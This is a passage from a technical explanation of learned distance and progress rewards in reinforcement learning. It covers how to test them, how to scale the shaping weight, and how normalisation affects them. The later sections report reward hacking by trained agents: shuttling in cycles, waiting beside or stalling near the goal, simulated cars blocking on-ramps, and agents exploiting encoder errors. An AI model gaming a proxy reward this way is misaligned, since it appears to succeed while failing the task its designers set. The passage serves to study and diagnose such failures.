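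The learned distance can also be wrong when an object moves behind something, just as it can in an unfamiliar state. In a test of ROLL's encoders, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues deleted 85 per cent of the puck's pixels from an image and searched a set of unobstructed images for the one with the nearest latent vector. With the object VAE alone, the puck in the retrieved image was on average 3.1 cm from its true position. Adding a network with a memory of earlier frames reduced the error to 2.2 cm. Training that network to produce the same vector with and without the obstruction reduced the error to about 1 cm.

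### Testing a distance before training on it

A designer can find many of these errors without training an agent. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* warns that a better policy does not show that the reward measured progress faithfully, so training an agent is a poor test on its own. The basic check is to compute the latent distance at each step of successful attempts that the encoder did not see in training, and compare it with the number of steps left.

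Two measures are common. *Monotonicity* is the share of moves on which the distance falls. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well the ranking of moments by latent distance agrees with their ranking by steps remaining, on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses only the order, so latent distance and steps can have different units.

In the five-cell corridor, the rescaled distance has a monotonicity of 100 per cent and a rank correlation of 1. The plain distance falls on two of the four moves, so its monotonicity is 50 per cent, but its rank correlation is still 0.67. That correlation looks acceptable even though the distance gives the agent no useful guidance in the first half of the corridor, so a designer should look at the whole curve as well.

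The number of steps left in a recording is also only an approximation of the shortest route, since even a successful attempt may include detours. In a maze or a simulator, the designer can compute the shortest route and compare the learned distance with it. For tasks with objects, another check is to compare latent distance with the object's measured distance from its goal, as in the ROLL experiment.

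Tests of learned progress rewards now apply the same measures to videos of robots. *SRPO* (2025) includes a benchmark with 700 successful attempts and 300 failures. It measures the share of steps on which progress rises, how clearly the scores separate successes from failures, and the rank correlation between progress and frame number, which robotics papers usually call *value-order correlation*. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes this correlation only on clean successes and uses other tests for attempts with retries or failures.

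Restricting the test to clean successes lets a model score well by tracking how much of the video has passed, because progress and time increase together in those videos. A model that output only the elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time meets the condition.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole by playing each successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. An accurate score should rise and then fall. A score that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, an average of 0. TOPReward-32B, which derives progress from a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete, scored 0.94 on the ordinary test and 0.25 on this one. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model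 from OpenAI that was prompted to revise its estimate after a setback, fell only from 0.99 to 0.96.

LIV, which measures the similarity between an image and a sentence, scored 0.08 on both tests. Its similarity measure has little to do with progress, and a reliance on time doesn't explain this, since reversing the video made no difference. Reward-Zero's CLIP score makes the same kind of comparison between image and text, so this result is a reason to test such a score on the task at hand before using it as a reward.

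### Which faults remain in current models

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Human annotators had marked when each task condition became true and when it stopped being true, so the test could include losses of progress. None of the models tracked these losses reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24 per cent of them when it was given the frames in order, and 36 per cent when it compared two frames at a time. RoboReward-4B, which grades progress on a five-point scale, detected 4 per cent. Robo-Dopamine 2.0-4B, given several camera views, detected 57 per cent, but only about 22 per cent of the losses it reported were real.

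*Robometer* (2026) presents examples in which its predicted progress falls sharply after the robot drops or spills something. The benchmark gives a better idea than these examples of how often the model catches such losses. Robometer-4B caught 26 per cent of all losses on the benchmark, and more than half of those in which the robot had achieved a condition and then lost it.

The median specialised model also gave false alarms on a quarter of the transitions where the robot had made progress, scoring them as setbacks. Used as a reward at every step, such a model would often penalise correct moves, as the plain Laplacian distance does in the corridor.

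The older bias towards appearance persists in a different form. General-purpose models were much better at noticing a dropped object than an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but an object placed neatly in the wrong box looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Liu and colleagues tested whether models make this check by keeping the video fixed and changing the object, action, placement or constraint named in the instruction. The versions of Robo-Dopamine they tested scored the original and altered instructions the same in more than half of the comparisons. Flora, the best model on this test, scored the original instruction above all four altered ones in 70 per cent of videos.

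Detours also remain a problem. A robot that pulls back to improve its grip moves away from the goal image, much as an agent walking round a wall moves away from the goal. Liang and colleagues note that a distance to the goal image can count this as lost progress. A related problem arises when the robot returns to a similar-looking position after completing more of the task. On *RoboValue* videos of this kind, Robometer's correlation was 0.02, compared with 0.86 on ordinary successes. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 0.9. TOPReward-32B did too, but progress still rises with time in these videos, so a measure of elapsed time alone would again score 1.

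Unfamiliar surroundings affect some models far more than others. When Liu and colleagues changed the scene's appearance, lighting and clutter, the correlation between TOPReward-8B's output and time fell from 0.82 to 0.64. ProcVLM's correlation, after it adapted to one demonstration of each task, fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol lost only about 0.01. Poor camera views are a more general problem. In Liang and colleagues' tests, nearly every model did worse when the camera missed the decisive part of the scene, and none could flag that the evidence was insufficient. When the view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

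The same models judge finished attempts much more reliably. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the videos by final score, the top tenth contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth would. This was true of RoboReward even though it missed nearly every loss of progress during the attempts. A designer can therefore have good reason to select training examples with a model but little reason to trust it as a reward at every step.

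## The scale of the distance reward against the task reward

A learned distance can rank every state correctly and still ruin performance on the task if it is too large or too small relative to the task reward. The shaping weight α is supposed to control this balance, but it multiplies the output of a network, and the size of that output depends on choices that have little to do with the task.

### A distance without a unit

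A VAE's latent distance has no natural unit, such as cells in a maze or centimetres on a table. The prior has a variance of 1 in every dimension, so two random vectors from it typically lie √(2d) apart, where d is the number of latent dimensions. This distance is 2 when d = 2 and 8 when d = 32. A designer who increases d from 2 to 32 to get sharper reconstructions may therefore quadruple the distance reward without changing α.

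Raising the VAE's β tends to shrink the distances between encodings. If the encodings match the prior overall, the variance of their means and the average noise variance σ² add up to 1 in each dimension. A small β allows precise encodings, and at σ = 0.1 the means have a variance of 0.99. A larger β favours noisier encodings, and at σ = 0.8 the variance of the means falls to 0.36, which makes the distances between them about 60 per cent of those at σ = 0.1.

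The scale of the distance reward also depends on the training images. Suppose one latent dimension records a puck's position along a table. The encoder spreads the positions in its training images over the range of the prior, whether they span 20 cm or a metre. Moving the puck by 10 cm therefore changes the reward about five times as much with an encoder trained on the 20 cm span as with one trained on the full metre.

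Some distances are easier to interpret than others. If every latent vector is scaled to length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart. A temporal distance is measured in steps, and a progress model's output usually lies between 0 and 1. For a VAE, it is hard to tell how much a weight of α = 0.1 matters without measuring the typical distance between a start and a goal.

### When the pit beats the goal

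A small example shows how much can depend on this number. An agent starts 10 steps from a goal that gives a reward of +1. Each step gives a reward of −α times the learned distance from the new state to the goal, and that distance exactly equals the number of steps left. Rewards are not discounted. A pit next to the start is also at distance 10, and falling into it ends the episode.

On the direct route the agent reaches states at distances 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, which add up to 45. Its return is therefore 1 − 45α. If it steps into the pit, it pays for one state at distance 10 and the episode is over, so its return is −10α. The pit is the better choice when

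−10α > 1 − 45α

which happens once α exceeds 1/35, or about 0.029. The agent has then learned correctly that a quick death costs less than a long walk past states with a distance penalty.

A different encoder might make every latent distance 10 times larger. The order of the states would stay the same, but the threshold would fall to 1/350, or about 0.003.

| α | Goal | Pit | Goal, distances × 10 | Pit, distances × 10 |
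|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −3.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −21.50 | −5.00 |

With α = 0.01, the first encoder leads the agent to the goal and the second leads it into the pit.

Dividing every distance by the starting distance removes the unit, and the threshold becomes 1/3.5, or about 0.29, for both encoders. The threshold still depends on the route's length, though. If the goal and the pit are both at distance 20, the threshold on the divided scale is about 0.12, because the agent collects more penalties on a longer walk while the reward for reaching the goal stays at 1. A weight tuned on nearby goals can therefore fail on distant ones.

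These thresholds also assume that the agent knows the direct route, which it doesn't at the start of training. Suppose it wanders for 100 steps at an average distance of 8 before it finds the goal. Its distance penalties total 800α, and the pit gives a higher return than this episode once α exceeds about 0.0013. At α = 0.01 the best policy still goes to the goal, but an agent that compares only the outcomes it has experienced may learn to enter the pit before it finds that policy.

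### When the signal is too weak

Making α tiny avoids the pit but brings back the original problem. From the start, the distance penalties total 45α if the agent steps towards the goal and then takes the direct route, and 66α if it steps away first. If α is 0.0001, the 21α advantage of the right first move is 0.0021, which an agent whose value estimates are off by 0.01 can't reliably detect. The agent would need an α of about 0.0005 or more.

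The usable range of α in this example is therefore fairly wide, from about 0.0005 to 0.029. Multiplying the distances by 10 shifts the range to about 0.00005 to 0.003, so a designer who keeps α = 0.01 when switching from the first encoder to the second will be above it.

A distance reward can also be strong in one place and weak in another, so that no single α suits both. Squaring the distance, as Lu and colleagues do, causes this. Moving from a latent distance of 2.0 to 1.9 improves the squared distance by 0.39, while moving from 0.2 to 0.1 improves it by only 0.03. An α large enough to guide the last few steps to the goal also scales up the penalties far from it. Squaring also makes the reward more sensitive to the scale of the latent vectors, because vectors that are 10 times longer give a reward that is 100 times larger.

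*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) gives an example of weak guidance near the goal. In one episode in a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot trained with the paper's baseline encoder entered the goal room. The predicted reward was high across most of that room and did not peak at the goal, so small changes in position made no clear difference to the estimated value. The robot doubled back near the goal and ran out of time.

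The distance reward can also be flat far from the goal. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the steps of a search tree by their latent distance from successful end points. Euclidean distance gave weaker results, and the paper's plausible explanation is that nodes deep in the tree crowd into a narrow region, where the distances between them are small and noisy. A larger α would not help much, because it would amplify the noise along with the signal. The paper instead switches to hyperbolic distance, which did consistently better.

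*GORDON* (2026) describes a further difficulty near the end of robot manipulation tasks, where several states may be close to the goal in latent space without meeting the condition for success. If a lid is resting on a jar but isn't screwed down, screwing it down may add almost nothing to the distance reward. The remaining incentive has to come from the task reward, which must therefore be large enough to affect what the agent learns.

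### How designers have set the weight

Wu and colleagues met the problem near the goal with their half-and-half mixture. Their sparse reward is −1 on every step that doesn't reach the goal and 0 on the step that does, so the agent trains on

r = ½ × (−1 or 0) − ½ × ‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

Reaching the goal removes a penalty of ½, even if the last step barely changes the latent distance. Further away, that penalty is constant, so the latent distance term guides the agent. This mixture would need care in a task where falling into a pit ends the episode, because a fixed penalty per step gives the agent another reason to end the episode early.

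The balance between the two rewards in the half-and-half formula depends on the size of the latent vectors. The repelling term in Wu and colleagues' objective normally pushes the average square of each latent coordinate towards 1. To control the scale of the distances, they lowered this target to 0.05 for the grid mazes and 0.1 for the continuous ones. With 20 latent dimensions and a target of 0.05, the squared length of a vector averages 20 × 0.05 = 1 if training meets the target exactly, so the latent vectors are about the same size as the sparse penalty. With the usual target of 1, every distance would be about 4.5 times larger, and the distance reward would have much more weight in the same formula.

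In their maze comparison, the Laplacian mixture won clearly when there were walls. The comparison used three 15-by-15-cell mazes, 50-step episodes and five random seeds. It is good evidence for the encoder but weaker evidence for the proportion, which stayed at one half throughout.

A more laborious method is to tune α separately for every encoder, as Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, did. Their encoder starts from a policy that can already reach many goals. It places two goals close together if the policy takes similar actions to reach them, and far apart if it takes different ones. The agent then trains on

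r = r_sparse − α‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

Ghosh and colleagues compared this encoder with VAEs and several others on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They tried weights α of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 for each encoder because, they explain, the representations may differ in both dimension and scale, which would make a common α unfair. They also tried 2 to 4 latent dimensions for the wheeled robot and 3 to 11 for the legged one. They could have added a term to each encoder's training objective to force all the representations to the same scale, but they preferred not to change the objectives.

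The encoders learned from a square two metres wide, but the agents then had to reach goals anywhere in a square eight metres wide, which made the task hard enough for shaping to matter. Agents rewarded by distance in the new representation learned faster and reached a better final result than those using the other learned representations. They performed about as well as agents given a hand-designed reward based on the position of the robot's centre of mass. Because each encoder had its own α, a badly chosen scale is unlikely to explain the gap between the learned representations.

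Testing five weights takes five times as many training runs for each encoder and robot as testing one. The designer also needs a way to detect success, because without it there is no task score for tuning α.

Designers who know the true distance can set the reward for each move directly, without using latent units. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents learn social norms, gives +6 for a move that shortens the shortest route to the goal and −6 for one that lengthens it. On familiar layouts, this raised task success from 10.7 to 39.0 per cent for a simple network and from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent for one designed for images. Joint success, which covers both the task and the norms, did not improve consistently. A large reward for progress might outweigh the penalties for breaking norms, but the experiment only compared agents trained with and without the reward. A version with ±1 would be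 needed to separate the effect of the reward's size from the effect of its presence.

### What sweeps of the weight have found

Two experiments from 2026 varied the shaping weight, and both got their best results at a middle value. Neither used plain latent distance to a goal, so they are a better guide to how performance changes with the weight than to which weight to choose.

*SLOPE* (2026), a robot-learning system that plans with a learned model of its environment, derives its shaping reward from the agent's own value estimates. A weight of 1.0 on this reward worked best, and performance fell at higher weights. The paper attributes the drop to strong shaping overshadowing the task reward. The shaping is potential-based, so it doesn't change the optimal policy at any positive weight, but a poor choice of scale can evidently still hinder learning.

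*ProSR* (2026) reports exact figures from a less closely related setting, in which a vision-language model learns to reason about space. It uses two shaping terms, "cf" and "drift", and the experiment varies one weight at a time with the other settings fixed.

| Shaping weight | Average score, "cf" term varied | Average score, "drift" term varied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.10 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
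| 0.20 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

A fourfold change in the "drift" weight changes the average score by at most 0.8 points. The paper gives no margin of error, so the small peak at 0.10 could be partly noise. One of its diagnostic measures of faulty reasoning changed much more, falling from 0.0186 to 0.0017 as the weight went from 0.05 to 0.10, then rising to 0.0049 at 0.20. An average score can therefore stay nearly the same while a more specific measure shows a change in behaviour.

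The best weight may also change during training. *AtomicRL* (2026) trained robot policies on long manipulation tasks, starting from a policy trained on few demonstrations. With its own training algorithm, rewards for finishing subtasks did better than a denser reward for progress within them. Dense rewards helped most while success was rare. Later they could dilute the reward for finishing and draw the policy towards local gains, so the system lowers their weight steadily over training. *LaGEA* (2025) also lowers the weight of its dense learned signal as the policy improves, to keep it from overpowering the sparse task reward.

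### Normalising and clipping the reward

Many training programs automatically rescale rewards to keep them in a convenient range. This can change the balance between the two rewards after the designer has chosen α.

One option is to normalise each reward separately by dividing it by its own standard deviation, a measure of spread. For a distance reward this cancels the encoder's unit, since distances that are 10 times larger have 10 times the spread. For a sparse task reward, it shrinks the reward for success as the agent improves. If one step in 10,000 earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.01 and the normalised reward for success is about 100. Once the agent succeeds on one step in 20, the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the normalised reward is about 4.6, less than a twentieth of what it was.

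Dividing a distance by its running average has a similar side effect. The method is common for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) implements one bonus that divides an embedding distance by its running root mean square and another that divides by a running mean. When the distance is to the goal, its running mean falls as the agent improves, so the penalty for a given distance grows. At distance 1, the penalty is 0.1α when the mean is 10 and α when the mean is 1. Computing the divisor once, from a fixed set of states and goals, removes the encoder's unit of distance and avoids this drift.

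Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the sum of the two rewards online can alter their effective relative scale. Dividing both parts by the same number preserves their ratio at that moment, but the divisor can change during training. If it falls from 5 to 0.5, the program trains on an old success stored as 0.2 alongside new distance penalties on a scale ten times larger.

Some programs also subtract the average reward, which can change which policy is best. In the pit example with α = 0.05, the pit returns −0.5 and the ten-step route to the goal returns −1.25. If the average reward per step is −0.25, subtracting it adds 0.25 to every step. The route to the goal then returns 1.25 and the pit −0.25, so the goal is now better than the pit. But the agent also earns 0.20 each time it enters a state one step from the goal, and 0.15 each time it enters a state two steps away. It does best by moving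 back and forth between them until time is nearly up.

Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, causes a different distortion. Suppose the goal in the pit example is worth 10 and α is 0.2. The direct route returns 10 − 9 = 1 and the pit returns −2, so the agent should go to the goal. If each step's reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, the goal is worth only 1, the penalties at distances 5 to 9 all become −1, and the smaller penalties don't change. The direct route now returns −6 and the pit −1, so the agent should choose the pit. Clipping also removes any difference in penalty between states at distance 5 and beyond. The exploration bonus with the running mean instead takes a logarithm after dividing, which compresses large distances more gently and keeps them in order.

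### Weights that cancel out

Some popular training methods for language models normalise returns within a group of attempts at the same task. The best known, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average return from each attempt's return and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting score determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

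If every attempt in a group fails, α cancels out of this calculation. Suppose four failed attempts end with progress of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and each attempt's return is α times its progress. The normalised scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether α is 1 or 0.001. If the fourth attempt succeeds instead, with full progress and a task reward of 1, then at α = 0.01 the three failures get almost the same score, about −0.58, and the success scores 1.73.

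*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long workflows, describes this cancellation in its own system. In one set of 192 attempts, divided into 24 groups, none succeeded, so the agent would have learned nothing from the task reward alone. With shaping, progress became the whole objective. According to the paper, this is safe only because its progress measure is exact. It cites other work from 2026 in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed when the shaping term did not match the task.

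A learned distance is seldom exact, but with group normalisation, a designer who doubts the encoder cannot reduce the effect of its errors by choosing a very small α if every attempt is failing. On a hard task, that is when the agent depends most on the distance.

Even when α doesn't cancel, its effect varies from group to group because the spread of returns varies too. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes this for language models that earn a bonus for short answers. It finds that a fixed shaping strength is poorly calibrated for dense rewards and adjusts the strength for each group.

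### An encoder that changes during training

This analysis assumes a fixed encoder. If the encoder keeps training alongside the agent, the scale of its distances can drift. In the pit example with α = 0.02, the agent should prefer the goal. If further training doubles all the latent distances, the threshold on α falls from 0.029 to 0.014, and the pit becomes the better choice even though α is the same.

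*When Distance Distracts* (2025) measured such a drift in reward models for language, which learn to score a preferred answer above a rejected one. The average distance between the representations of the two answers shifted substantially during training on both datasets the paper examined. As with distances to a goal, the drift occurs because the network that defines the space is still learning. The paper corrects for it by comparing each distance with a running average. For a goal distance, that average would also change as the agent progresses, so a fixed set of state pairs is a better reference. The designer can remeasure the distances between these pairs after each update and adjust α to compensate.

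Drift doesn't always do visible harm. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained their Laplacian encoder alongside the agent and got results equivalent to those with a fixed encoder. Random starting positions in their mazes let even a random policy explore efficiently, so the encoder had good data from the beginning. An encoder has the most left to learn in tasks where exploration is difficult, and they leave open what happens in those tasks.

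Stored data can make the drift worse. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer holds the rewards themselves, a batch may contain distances in several different units. Recomputing the rewards with the current encoder, as RIG does, puts the whole batch in one unit, but the agent's value estimates still reflect the old unit until further training corrects them. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the shaping signal only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer when it changes, which wastes some data. That review found no controlled study of which compromise works best.

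Stored latent vectors raise the same problem. One exploration method in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* compares new states to a queue of 2,048 stored vectors, but doesn't update those vectors as the encoder continues to train. A goal vector computed once at the start of training would also become outdated. The agent could then be exactly at the goal and still receive a penalty, because the current encoder would no longer map the goal to the stored vector.

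The simplest precaution is to train the encoder first and then freeze it, as Lu and colleagues did. When random exploration gives too little data for this, they propose starting with the task reward alone and adding the distance reward only after the training loss shows that the encoder has reached a certain quality. Bahrpeyma advises monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately. If the total rises while the task reward stays flat, the agent is collecting more distance reward without getting better at the task.

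## How agents exploit a distance reward

An agent can exploit a distance reward by moving in cycles, by waiting beside the goal, or by reaching a state that the encoder wrongly places near the goal. All three are forms of *reward hacking*, in which the agent scores well on a proxy reward and poorly on the task reward. Cycling and waiting can earn the most proxy reward even when every distance is correct, so a designer can calculate the risk in advance. Designers often discover encoder errors only after an agent has found them.

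### A definition relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that this description leaves open what counts as a proxy and how poor the result has to be. An agent trained on the negative of the task reward will do terribly, but the negative was never a reasonable proxy. The description also needs a threshold for a poor result, because almost any proxy leads to somewhat less than the best possible task reward.

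They settle both by comparing the agent with a *reference policy*, which the paper calls the base policy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that this policy represents the behaviour on which the proxy is based. The designer may have had that behaviour in mind when writing the reward, or a network may have learned the reward from recordings of it.

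Write R for the task reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the expected return of a policy π under R. Reward hacking occurs when two conditions hold:

1. Over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, R̃ and R have a positive correlation.
2. A policy π optimised for R̃ earns less task reward than the reference policy: J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R).

In one simulation, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The task is to keep total commute time low, and the proxy reward is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed is associated with lower commute time. But when the autonomous cars are trained on average speed alone, they block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars stuck behind them never arrive. The median task score over five runs is −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy.

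For a learned distance, the natural reference policy is the behaviour recorded to train the encoder, but this choice fails if that behaviour never reaches the goal. A sparse task reward is then 0 on every recorded step, so it cannot correlate with the distance reward, and no policy can score lower than the reference. In that case the designer needs a reference policy that sometimes succeeds, such as the policy that produced a set of demonstrations.

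Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish a policy that hacks from a proxy that is *hackable*, meaning that an optimal policy for the proxy does worse on the task than the reference policy. If a reward makes cycling or waiting optimal, a better learning algorithm will only find that behaviour more reliably. With an imperfect encoder, the designer rarely knows what the optimal policy is. The agent can exploit only the encoder errors it encounters, so the outcome depends on how widely it explores and how long it trains.

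### Going in cycles

Let Φ(s) be the closeness of state s to the goal, with higher values nearer the goal. The bonus

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

rewards every approach and charges nothing for a retreat. This is the form of reward that sent the bicycle round in circles.

Take any loop that returns the agent to its starting state after L steps. Since Φ ends where it began, the rises along the loop add up to the same amount as the falls. The agent collects the rises, which are half of the total change:

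gain per loop = ½ Σ |Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)|

The gain is positive unless Φ stays constant all the way round. Each further loop comes L steps later, so its reward counts γ^L times as much as that of the loop before. If the gain comes on the first step of each loop, looping forever is worth

gain × (1 + γ^L + γ^2L + …) = gain / (1 − γ^L)

The value that Khabibullaev and Dandekar give for shuttling on their grid comes from this formula. The starting distance is √72 cells, so two neighbouring cells in line with the goal differ in closeness by 1/√72, or 0.118. The six actions of a round trip are two steps and four turns. With γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth

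0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, which is always less than 1.

This comparison leaves out the bonus the agent earns on the way to the goal and the time it needs to reach two cells in line with the goal. Both are easy to include if the grid has no barrier and the agent starts facing along the top row. The direct trip then takes 13 actions and earns a discounted total of about 1.79, of which 0.93 is approach bonus and 0.85 is task reward. An agent that walks along the top row, turns towards the goal and shuttles between the two cells until time runs out earns about 2.09. If the designer halves the bonus, the direct trip earns 1.32 and shuttling earns 1.04, so the direct trip is better.

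With the full bonus, the agent earns even more total reward by shuttling until time is almost up and then going to the goal. It completes every episode but collects a task reward of only about 0.1, so a designer who checked only the success rate would miss the problem.

A learned closeness score can rise and fall repeatedly even when the robot isn't moving. Suppose the score alternates between 0.50 and 0.52 at each step. If increases are rewarded and decreases aren't penalised, the robot earns 0.02 on every second step, or 1.0 over 100 steps. It would earn the same amount for going from no progress to complete success. *RARM* reports that its network's raw scores can jitter like this and destabilise training.

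Penalizing moves away from the goal stops an agent from gaining reward by going back and forth if every reward is the change in a single number assigned to each state, because the rises and falls cancel. They may not cancel if a model predicts the change by comparing two images. Suppose the model adds 0.2 whenever the robot picks up a cup, but subtracts 0.2 only when it detects a drop. If it detects 36 per cent of losses, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on pairs of frames, the robot would gain 0.128 on average each time it picked up the cup and dropped it, and could repeat this indefinitely.

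### Waiting beside the goal

An agent doesn't have to move at all if it earns reward simply for being close. Suppose it stands one step from the goal and earns α times its closeness at every step. Closeness is 0.9 where it stands and 1 at the goal. Reaching the goal also earns the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the two options are worth

waiting forever: 0.9α × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.9α / 0.01 = 90α

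finishing now: 1 + α

The agent earns more by waiting than by finishing when 90α > 1 + α, or when α exceeds 1/89 (about 0.011). At α = 0.05, waiting earns 4.5 and finishing earns 1.05, because the agent collects the closeness reward at every step but the task reward only once.

A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to delay reaching the goal. Each step of delay earns 0.9α and reduces the value of finishing by 1 per cent, so delay is worthwhile whenever 0.9α > 0.01(1 + α), or α > 1/89, however much time is left. Above this threshold, an agent that can keep track of time should wait until the last step to finish. The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor, and falls to about 0.0011 if γ is 0.999.

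Whether this problem arises depends on the sign of the reward and on how episodes end. If the agent is instead penalized by α times its distance at every step, it loses 0.1α for each step it waits at a distance of 0.1, so it has a reason to finish. But dying quickly can then become attractive, as in the pit example. If episodes have a fixed length and the agent keeps receiving a closeness of 1 at the goal, it gets more reward for standing on the goal than for standing beside it.

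Rewards that accumulate at every step are also common when language models write the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined reward code that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid tasks. One of the two recurring faults was "reward flooding", where the extra rewards build up without the agent completing the task. On a task with a gap in a line of lava, agents succeeded in 64 per cent of episodes without shaping and 38 per cent with the model's first reward function, averaged over ten runs. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of flooding from that of other mistakes in the code.

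Wang and colleagues treat an average shaped reward above 0.5 combined with a success rate below 20 per cent as a warning sign. They use this only as a rule of thumb, because it also raises false alarms. It requires a reliable measure of success, which a robot that learns from a goal image may not have. They also note that giving a bonus only once per milestone stops the bonus from accumulating, but can still change which route the agent prefers.

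### Stalling near the end of a robot task

Rewarding the *change* in closeness removes most of the incentive to wait, because an agent that stays put earns nothing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that some of it remains. Their system trains robots on a learned progress score Φ between 0 and 1. If the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the episode continues indefinitely, the discounted total is

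−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The agent's actions don't affect its starting progress, Φ(s₀). The rest of the return amounts to a small reward for progress at every step, so the agent gains by reaching a high progress score and holding it. A risky final move, such as pushing a plug into a socket, could lower that score.

Tan and colleagues tested a potential-based reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), on three real-robot tasks. Their full system, which uses this reward, succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time. Without it, the success rate fell to 41.3 per cent, and they describe robots that reached "good-enough" states and stalled there.

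The formula alone hardly explains so large a drop. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards differ by at most 0.01 per step. Under the simpler reward, a robot at 0.9 progress earns nothing by waiting and 0.1 by finishing, plus any reward for completion. So stalling is optimal only if the last move is quite likely to undo earlier progress. The result is good evidence that robots rewarded for progress can get stuck just short of success, but it doesn't show that stalling was the best policy under that reward.

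### Satisfying the encoder instead of the task

The simplest example of an exploitable observation is a grid world that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. A robot has to water tomatoes, but it can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The proxy gives extra reward for standing there. Optimising the proxy reduced the task score to 2.35, from 5.86 for the reference policy. The grid's designers added this error deliberately, unlike the errors in a learned reward.

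Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, reported an early case with a learned reward. They trained a classifier on many tasks so that, given only five images of success at a new task, it could estimate whether the current image also showed success. Their simulated robot had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape. Because the classifier could be overconfident, they gave a reward only when its estimated probability of success exceeded a threshold.

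Xie and colleagues used a classifier's output as the reward for a robot arranging a rope of pearls. On 30 new rope shapes, the median distance between the pearls and their correct positions was 0.27 with the classifier, compared with 0.59 for latent distance in an autoencoder, 0.54 for pixel distance and 0.16 for a reward based on the true positions. In most of the tasks where the robot did badly, it had still maximised the classifier's output, and Xie and colleagues concluded that training was exploiting inaccuracies in the classifier. But the classifier led to much better results than either distance, so evidence of exploitation is not always a reason to go back to a simpler reward.

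The same method worked well in a 3D navigation task, where the agent had to approach a particular object. It succeeded in 77.8 per cent of 45 trials, compared with 44.0 per cent for autoencoder distance and 33.0 per cent for pixel distance. One likely reason is that this agent had fewer ways to produce a misleading image. Over 30 steps, it could only move forward, turn or stand still among objects the classifier had seen in training, whereas a gripper can bend a rope into many shapes that don't appear in any training image.

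### False positives in vision-language rewards

A reward that compares images with a sentence can be wrong across large parts of the environment. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that earn extra reward when their behaviour matches a written instruction. This extra reward, like Reward-Zero's CLIP score, depends on the cosine similarity between latent vectors.

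The similarity scores were first checked without training an agent, using matching pairs of recordings and instructions that had been deliberately spoiled. Some pairs were spoiled by reversing the recording, for example, and others by adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or removing one. The spoiled pairs should have scored low, but many still scored high. An agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it could therefore earn much of the reward by repairing it while it was still running.

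They then trained agents on three games with sparse rewards, adding rewards from either Pixl2R, which scores a single frame, or ELLM−, which scores changes over time. For comparison, they also trained agents with no extra reward and agents with DEIR, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
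| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents given either vision-language reward scored no higher in any of the games than agents given no extra reward. Averaged over the three games, the two rewards' scores were 49 and 41 per cent below DEIR's. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues also saw agents settle for the easiest rewarded behaviour, such as moving in the right general direction, instead of making the well-timed jumps the task requires.

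The encoders had been fine-tuned on recordings of expert play in these games. Experts seldom fall off cliffs, so a score can match the task well on expert play but fail on a beginner's. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition describes this breakdown, with the experts as the reference policy.

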